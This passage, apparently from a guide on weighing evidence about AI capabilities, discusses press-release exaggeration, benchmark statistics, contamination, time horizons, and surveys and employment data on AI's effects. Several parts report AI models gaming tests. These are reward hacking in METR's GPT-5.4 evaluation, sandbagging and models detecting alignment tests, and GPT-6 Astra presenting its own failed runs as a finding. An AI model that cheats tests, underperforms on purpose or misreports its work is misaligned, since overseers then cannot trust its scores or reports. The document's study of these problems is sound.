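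A critic of the coverage pointed out that the test used a stand-in for Firefox 147 that lacked some of the browser's important defenses, and that nearly all successful attempts relied on the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers had since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos fully succeeded in only 4.4% of attempts. Both the 72% and the 4.4% come from Anthropic's own testing. The company had disclosed the qualification, but people who repeated the 72% left it out.

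The 72% is the success rate on a browser that contains two particularly useful bugs, so it is weak evidence about browsers in general. Hundreds of runs that exploit the same two bugs are also closer to two observations than to hundreds. But 4.4% is not the "true" rate either. An attacker needs only one bug that works, so picking out the two most useful ones and exploiting them consistently is a real skill. Opus 4.6 had the same two bugs available and succeeded 1% of the time. Comparing that 1% with Mythos's 4.4% would be unfair to Mythos, because only Mythos's figure comes from the harder version of the test.

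The missing defenses are a more serious limitation for conclusions about real users. In GRADE's terms this is indirectness, because the test used a weaker target than the one people worry about. The evidence strongly supports the claim that Mythos could exploit some browser flaws under test conditions, and gives good reason to think it was better at this than Opus 4.6. It does not establish how often the model could attack an up-to-date browser with all its defenses in place.

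The critic also objected that the model might have read about the bugs during training, since they were already public, and that independent testers had found many of the flaws Anthropic had announced using much smaller models that anyone can download. However, those testers had isolated the relevant passages of code before giving them to the models. Spotting a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it in a large program, so their result does not show that the smaller models could have made the same discoveries.

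The critic also suspected that Anthropic was building excitement before selling shares to the public. One reply was that companies do not usually advertise a business product by calling it dangerous, or publish mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to discover. Another was that the critic examined evidence of progress more strictly than evidence of its limits. Neither side can establish the company's motives from the announcement, and readers do not need to. A financial interest is a reason to look for missing comparisons and unreported failures, as GRADE raters do when companies have paid for most of the trials, but it does not show that any particular figure is false.

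In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan, a researcher who works on testing AI models, looks at past company announcements and finds that specific statements about test results are almost always correct, but the broader claims built on them often mislead. Companies choose which tests to report and which rival models to compare with. They can also make a model look less capable than it is. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan biological attacks, it treated five parts of one task as separate questions, applied a stricter statistical threshold to each, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that adding the parts together would have shown a significant effect.

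Some claims about software flaws are easier to check than the browser figures. A program's developers can reproduce a flaw that a company reports to them, and their fix is public evidence that the flaw existed. Until the fix is available, the company has good reason to keep the details secret, and outsiders have to take its word for how many flaws it found and how serious they are.

### From the company to the headline

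Claims often lose their qualifications as they spread. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Erdős problems are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of which are still unsolved. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs them, objected that Weil's post misrepresented what had happened. The site listed a problem as "open" if Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the problems.

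Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicized the results, acknowledged that the model had only found solutions in existing literature, but said this was still useful. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that GPT-5 could find relevant papers that the person who runs a specialist website had missed.

The episode also shows a limit of self-verifying outputs. The claim that AI solved an open problem is true only if the solution is correct and nobody had found it before. A program such as Lean can check that the solution is correct, but checking that it is new requires a literature search by people who know the field. Novelty was hardly in doubt for the Riemann hypothesis, because every number theorist would have heard of an accepted proof, but a correct solution to an obscure problem may be decades old.

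The October correction of the false announcement removed the evidence for the claim that AI could solve open Erdős problems, but it provided no evidence against that claim. Anyone who concluded from the correction that AI could not solve such problems would have been wrong within months. By January 2026, Lean's project history recorded new proofs of previously open Erdős problems by people working with AI. An AI system later proved problem 1196 using a standard function from number theory. Mathematicians had habitually translated the question into one about probability and overlooked this more direct route.

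Research on how exaggeration spreads from press releases is most thorough in medicine. In 2014, Petroc Sumner of Cardiff University and colleagues checked for three kinds of exaggeration by comparing 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the scientific papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, when the press release did | When the press release did not |
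|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers stronger than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results from animals applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the universities' own press releases. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and reporters may have exaggerated some of the same findings independently. But the differences are large, and reporters often work directly from press releases. Exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage, so press officers seemed to gain little by exaggerating.

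There is evidence that reporters rely on AI companies. In 2018 researchers at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the people the articles cited came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. These figures are old and come from one country, and AI has since become a much bigger story, so the proportions could be quite different now. Studies of this kind also don't establish how often AI companies exaggerate.

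A headline can omit qualifications that appear in the article. Anthropic recently reported that Mythos Preview had found improved attacks on two encryption methods. A forum comment by urushitan quotes the company's statement that the attacks "do not currently affect any production systems". The headline of TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours* omits this and the fact that the test used a weakened version of the method, though the summary below it includes both. People who read only the headline would probably misjudge how important the result was.

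### Why ten articles can count once

Ten news articles that all rely on one announcement are no more evidence than one article, because an error in the announcement would make all ten wrong. Suppose a report is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, while ten copies of one report would multiply them by only 3.

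Medical reviewers have learned to check whether several reports describe the same study. In 1997, Martin Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers testing ondansetron, a drug against vomiting after surgery, had published some patients' results more than once, often without saying so. Including the duplicates made the drug seem 23% more effective than it was, because trials with better results were more likely to appear twice. Cochrane's reviewers now group all reports of a study and count them as one. For AI news, the equivalent is to trace each article back to the test, document or witness it relies on.

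Tracing claims to their source would have helped people alarmed by rumors about encryption in late November 2026. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) traces the story to a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Based on several sources he considered reliable, Aaronson was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more major results relevant to breaking codes. Elon Musk and others spread the story, which turned into a rumor that AI had found a much faster way to factor large numbers. Such a method could have threatened RSA, but Aaronson had not reported one in his post.

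On November 30, Anthropic published a paper on theoretical attacks against encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* that the paper did not break RSA. The paper was consistent with Aaronson's original statement, at least in Anthropic's case. People had added the claim about factoring as they repeated the story, and further repetition added no evidence for it.

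An article adds evidence when its reporter finds something out independently. *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi considered the work important and that Yael Tauman Kalai, a cryptographer at MIT, judged that it would not threaten today's encryption. Such opinions are evidence independent of Anthropic's announcement to the extent that the experts have examined the work themselves. Experts who comment only on the company's description can say whether the claim is plausible, but cannot confirm that it is true.

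## Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. Unlike a video of one successful run, a score includes the failures, so it can support a claim about how reliably a model does something.

Benchmarks are popular because, once somebody has written the tasks, running them on another model is cheap compared with a trial involving people. Other testers can also repeat the run, and every model faces the same tasks, so testers can compare models released years apart. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared successive models on four measures and found a clear acceleration, which seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. A collection of demonstrations could not have shown this change of pace. Epoch cautions that its measures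 mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers can train models directly on such tasks, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

### How a score is made

Benchmark designers first decide which tasks to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields. They chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and law, and deliberately left out government and real estate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so a benchmark with more software tasks might have had a different winner.

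The choice of tasks can also lower scores. Test makers often drop tasks that models have mastered, which keeps the test difficult but hides some of the progress. Separately, automatic grading pushes test makers toward tasks that a machine can score. *Best Practice*, a guide to automated tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that this can favor convenient stand-ins over the ability people care about.

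The second decision is how to elicit the model's performance. A model working on a long task needs a "harness", the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that a model may complete a task in one harness but never in a simpler one. Performance also depends on the computing budget. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, raised the budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI advises testers to describe a score that is still rising with the budget as a lower bound.

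Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers tune their prompts on the same questions they report. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the prompt. A tester who tries 20 prompts and reports the best result will get about 87% through luck alone. The International Network calls tuning and reporting on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% unseen until the final run.

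Testers then decide how many attempts to allow and how to combine them. The table shows what happens with five independent attempts at each task.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least 1 of 5 succeeds | At least 3 of 5 succeed | All 5 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | 32% | 1% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% | 8% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 94% | 33% |

All three columns are legitimate, but they measure different things. The first suits problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs, because the user can discard the failures. The last suits work in which every mistake is serious. A reader who sees "92%" without the scoring rule could easily mistake a model that usually fails for one that almost always succeeds.

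Grading is simplest when each question has one right answer. For essays, plans and reports, testers often use another language model as the judge. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* cites studies in which such judges gave higher grades to models from their own family, to longer answers and to certain styles of writing. The paper proposes a statistical model that treats the grader as one influence on the score, so researchers can compare the tested models and estimate how far an AI judge departs from human graders in the same analysis. This requires human grades for at least some of the answers.

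The next decision is how to average results. If model A scores 70% on each of five tests, and model B scores 69% on four of them and 79% on the fifth, B has the higher average (71%) despite scoring lower on four of the five tests. Real averages hide similar differences. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software tests alone.

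Finally, developers choose which scores to publish. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as a leader in several areas, including software engineering. It reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Epoch's measure put a rival ahead in software. OpenAI and Epoch could both be right, since they may have used different tests, but a customer who read only the announcement would not learn of Epoch's result. A test with scores this close to 100% is also "saturated", meaning it can no longer distinguish a very good model from a better one.

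### Sampling error

Even a well-made test contains only a sample of the possible questions, so luck affects the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard formulas. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, the standard error of its score on n independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on 100 questions, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 72% to 88%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

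Suppose a second model scores 84% on the same questions, with a standard error of 3.7 points. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of √(4.0² + 3.7²), or 5.4 points, and a 4-point lead would be weak evidence that the second model is better. But the scores are related, because a hard question tends to lower both. Comparing the models question by question removes this shared variation. Suppose the answers were as follows.

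| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 78 | 2 |
| First model wrong | 6 | 14 |

Only the eight questions on which the models differed help show which is better. The standard error of the difference is now √((0.08 − 0.04²)/100), or 2.8 points. Getting the same precision from unrelated samples would take almost four times as many questions. The lead is still 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 400 questions and the same proportions, it would be 2.9 standard errors, which would be fairly convincing.

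Related questions make a benchmark score less precise. If a test asks five questions about each of 20 passages, a model that misreads a passage may get all five wrong, so the 100 questions provide less information than 100 unrelated ones. For groups of m questions whose results have correlation r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is √3, so the standard error rises from 4 points to 6.9.

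Published error bars are often too small. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, cites Miller's finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 analysis by Messing, who found that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. On that estimate, a reported standard error of 2 points should be between 3.3 and 5 points.

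Scores also vary by chance because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *evalci* notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Repeating each question reduces this noise, but not the variation that comes from which questions are on the test. A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a larger test with the same fault narrows the interval without correcting the error.

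### Contamination, faulty tasks and cheating

Contamination means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. Researchers can test for it directly by writing new questions of the same difficulty and seeing whether scores fall. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but many of the strongest showed little drop. Contamination therefore varies too much between models for readers to correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

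Faulty tasks are also common. Aryo Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 questions from MMLU, for years a standard test of general knowledge, and estimated in 2025 that 6.5% of the test's questions contained errors. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Benchmarks for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can also have faulty scoring. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that one counted empty responses as successes, and that faults of this kind could misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

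SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source programs, and a model passes a task if its repair satisfies a set of hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected working repairs. OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original repair or details of the wording for some tasks. A model that remembers the original repair can pass a test that wrongly rejects other working repairs, so near the top of the scale a higher score could reflect better memory instead of better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

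A model can also exploit the test, which researchers call reward hacking. The International Network's examples include searching for the answers online, disabling checks that a program fails and finding solution files left in the test environment. Testers can cut off internet access and read records of what the model did. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the first results implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some tasks, and counting only honest successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. The higher figure counts cheating as success, but the lower one could be too low, since the model might have been able to do those tasks properly.

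### Leaderboards

Developers often describe the model at the top of a leaderboard as "state of the art". A paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), tests what this phrase implies. Most readers would expect such a model to lead by a meaningful margin, to win on most tasks, and to stay ahead if one dataset were removed. In an analysis of ten public leaderboards from different fields, at least one of these expectations failed in more than half of the comparisons between top models. The gap between first and second place ranged from 0.08% to 1.87%. The lead often came from a few unusual datasets, even on leaderboards with many tasks. *Position* asks only for wording that matches the results, such as "highest average score", not for more experiments.

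*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) makes a similar point with a "claim ladder" of five steps: a method achieves a stated score, beats rivals under matched conditions, does so because of the idea its inventors propose, keeps its advantage on new data, and improves the real task. A leaderboard normally supports the first two claims at most, and the results from the ten leaderboards suggest that even the second is often doubtful.

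Leaderboards can also reward developers for entering many times. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would still have been about two standard errors above its true level by chance. The versions probably did differ in quality, so some of the advantage of picking the best would have been real. This problem is close to publication bias in medicine, and publishing every entry would be a similar remedy.

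### Whether a test measures what its name says

A score can be precise and honestly reported and still not measure the ability the benchmark is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced or studied benchmarks at leading conferences for evidence of construct validity. Only about 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so for most of these benchmarks readers cannot tell whether a difference between models is larger than chance would produce. The review recommends that test makers first define the ability, then justify each task as a sample of it.

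Researchers can also check construct validity from the scores. Two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should not agree so closely that they seem to measure one thing (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks from the social sciences to 56 benchmarks. The split between mathematics and software in Epoch's index is a small example of what these checks can reveal. If both kinds of test measured a single general ability, GPT-6 Astra should lead on both or neither, apart from error.

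### Evaluation awareness

Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. An alignment test examines how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it breaks a rule when it seems to be unobserved. This is a serious problem for such tests, because a model's good behavior may not carry over to ordinary use if it suspects a test.

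A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is a smaller problem for capability scores. Recognizing a test does not give the model the answers, and if it solves a hard problem during the test, it has still solved it. The figure comes from alignment tests, so it is not an estimate of how often the model recognizes a programming or chemistry benchmark. A model may also consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility.

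A model that detects it is being tested could get a misleadingly high or low capability score. It might work more carefully than it does for ordinary users, so the score would overstate its everyday reliability. It might also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging matters most for claims that a model lacks a capability, because a low score supports such a claim only if the model was trying to do well.

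Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by telling it, in effect, that high scores might lead developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI's playbook, the model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third test. In 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the samples without the threat. The results are good evidence that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag under those conditions, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it did not suspect it was being tested for sandbagging.

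How often a model is aware of being tested does not show how much that awareness affects its behavior. The LessWrong essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a different measure, taken from behavioral audits in which Anthropic's investigators examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2. They found that an internal sense of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Testers could estimate this by running the same tasks with and without the cues that suggest a test. They cannot just select the runs in which a model mentions no suspicion, since it may have noticed the test without writing that down.

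### Time horizons and harder measurement

METR tries to make scores easier to interpret by reporting time horizons. It records how long skilled people take to complete each task, then gives the tasks to a model. It fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. A model with a four-hour horizon and a β of 1 would succeed on only 20% of 16-hour tasks. A time horizon is more informative than "62% on a benchmark", but it depends on the human times, the shape of the curve and having enough tasks near the limit of the model's ability.

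The same proportional gain in an AI's time horizon can be a larger or smaller improvement depending on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

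Long tasks are now the main weakness of these benchmarks. METR had to expand its task set because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks, that researchers had often guessed how long those tasks would take people, and that the model had nearly saturated the test. When a model passes almost every task, the estimate depends on only a handful of them.

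The growth trend in METR's time horizons is better supported than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, and including people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon together and does not change the trend. The doubling time could change if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues more broadly that the study's design is not good enough to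 justify how heavily forecasters rely on it. That criticism applies more to the exact horizons than to the finding that they have grown quickly.

In November 2026 METR published a new round of results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

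These judgment tasks are closer to what researchers do, but experts have to grade each answer, which is slow and expensive, and they may disagree. Part of the gap between the two kinds of task may therefore reflect the graders' standards. Still, small disagreements among graders would not explain a result as low as "not one useful design". This result is evidence that the rapid trend on tasks with checkable answers does not extend automatically to the rest of research.

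### What scores predict

A benchmark score is a surrogate measure of what a model will do at work, like the extra heartbeats in the arrhythmia trial. Results from a laboratory trial have already conflicted with those from biology benchmarks. The most direct check is to have models do real work and grade it as an employer would.

Epoch has tested models on tasks from its own office, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in October. Staff graded each piece of work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average, but all of the work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. The requirements a model meets may also be the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra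 set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

A month later Epoch tested their successors. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the office tasks, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested met the standard for employees. In October, two models with similar index scores had also done equally well at the work. So models that nearly tie on the index may perform equally well at work or very differently.

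The 17-point gap should not replace the index as a general ranking, because it comes from one organization's tasks and its own staff's standards. A law firm or a hospital might find a different gap. The result also depends on how Epoch defines success. Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead on the share of requirements met, and its work would probably need less correction, but neither model produced work that Epoch could accept unchanged on any task.

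Time horizons also transfer poorly to work outside the test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios do not measure the error in METR's own tests, because the horizons were extrapolated and the companies may define a task or a success differently. But the definitions would have to differ greatly to explain a factor of 33, so forecasters have little basis for treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job a model can take over.

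Scores are more useful for choosing which models to try. A model that fails simple programming tests after a fair attempt at elicitation is unlikely to manage a large software project. A buyer can use a cheap benchmark to reduce 30 candidates to three before paying people to grade real work. Grading real work can lead directly to a decision. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its office test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate chart-making.

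## Surveys, usage records and employment data

Benchmarks test a model on tasks that their designers chose, while surveys, usage records and employment data describe people using AI in their own jobs. Some of these datasets cover millions of workers, but none uses random assignment. To know what AI changed, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. Survey researchers ask workers to imagine this, analysts of usage records often have an AI model estimate it, and labor economists infer it from people in other jobs or firms.

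### What workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. The median estimate of how much AI increased the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

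METR defined value as what the workers, their teams or their managers would find valuable. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. The two differ because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Repeating that week's work without AI would take 0.9 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 weeks, so the researcher can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is barely useful, and the researcher would never have built it by hand, the week's work is worth little more than it would have been without AI. METR considers value closer to what matters, though harder for people to judge.

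METR surveyed a convenience sample of people it could reach through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR paid about 70% of the participants, $200 on average. People who finish a long survey about AI may have unusually strong views on it, and half of these participants regularly used Claude Code. The medians may therefore be quite different from those of technical workers in general, and recruiting more people in the same way wouldn't make the sample more representative.

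METR asked about value in three ways to check whether people's answers were consistent. It asked how many months they would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Somebody who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the third. The answers were moderately correlated, although answers to the months and fraction questions were less consistent with each other than METR expected. METR removed 10 of the 359 respondents for contradictory or impossible answers.

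These checks can catch careless answers but not sincere mistakes. Someone who wrongly believes that AI has doubled their output will answer "two months", "two copies" and "half", and pass every check. METR therefore looked closely at seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic, or may have overcorrected, because they knew that developers in an earlier METR trial had overestimated AI's effect on their speed by 40 percentage points on average.

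Survey answers are more reliable when they concern something respondents can observe. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a survey by the Banque de France, the French central bank, of firms with at least 20 employees in manufacturing, construction and some services. In that survey, 67% of firms used generative AI, and 31% of those users said they had already seen productivity gains. The usage figure is stronger evidence because managers can usually tell whether their firm uses AI, but to judge productivity gains they have to estimate how the firm would have performed without it.

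### Time saved, estimated from usage records

AI companies have records of millions of conversations with their models. To estimate the time saved, they can give a model a past conversation and ask it how long a skilled person would have needed for the task without AI, then compare this with the time the task took with AI. Anthropic did this in November 2025 for 100,000 conversations with Claude. It estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that Claude reduced the time by about 80%. The estimate left out the time people spent outside the conversation, such as time spent checking and correcting the answer.

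METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers seven of METR's technical staff, who used Claude Code in January 2026. Their estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The post's author calls these figures a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

Reported time savings can overstate the overall gain, partly because they cover only tasks for which people chose to use AI. Suppose AI makes someone ten times as fast at tasks that used to take 20% of the week. Those tasks now take 2%, so the same week's work takes 82% as long as before, and the person is only about 1.2 times as fast overall. If the person then uses AI for many extra tasks of little value, the reported savings will look even larger.

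Epoch AI made a similar estimate from public records of 41 core contributors to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. AI judges estimated how long each accepted contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' days included more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. As with METR's time horizons, the increase is better supported than either figure alone. But if AI tends to write longer code and the judges mistake length for effort, part of the increase is not real.

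A company's usage records also omit people who don't use its product, including those who tried it and gave up, and work that its customers do without AI. Epoch counted only contributions that the project accepted, so its data omit time wasted on failed attempts. These gaps matter less for a descriptive claim, such as one about the share of a company's conversations that concern programming, than for a claim about how much AI has raised productivity.

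### Employment data from three countries

Studies of AI and jobs often start by rating each occupation's exposure to AI, which is roughly how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Researchers then check whether employment has changed differently in more exposed occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes this approach. Exposure is only a proxy for AI use, because an occupation can be highly exposed even if many of its employers have not adopted AI.

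*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month and divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's 19% gap is how far young people's employment in the two most exposed groups fell short of the level it would have reached if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

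About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and total employment of this age group fell by only 1.9%, so the gap does not mean that 19% of young people in the exposed occupations lost their jobs. If a young person becomes an electrician instead of a programmer, the exposed occupations have one fewer worker and the less exposed ones have one more, so the gap widens although nobody is out of work. The researchers also found that employers were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more.

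Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of occupations, so a general decline in those occupations cannot easily explain the fall among young workers. A general slowdown in hiring might explain it, because people starting their careers depend on being hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where entry patterns differ less between exposed and unexposed occupations.

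The researchers also tested several rival explanations by adjusting for them statistically. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth. The confidence intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
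| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the difference. Remote work is another plausible explanation. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports on research finding that it weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. Its effect is hard to separate from AI's because jobs that people can do from home tend to be easier to automate, as Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out about France. In the American data, however, adjusting for remote work removes only a small part of the difference.

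Adjusting for education halves the difference and leaves an interval that includes zero. Payroll records alone are not enough to determine whether the adjustment is appropriate. If graduates' prospects worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, education is a confounder and the smaller figure is the better estimate. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

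Timing is another problem, because employment in more and less exposed occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study that reported a 16% decline, call the AI explanation flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, then fell below it. They also find that the losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, not in those where they mostly use it as an aid. Explanations based on interest rates or remote work would not predict this. Even so, their summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), describes the results as patterns, not as estimates of AI's effect.

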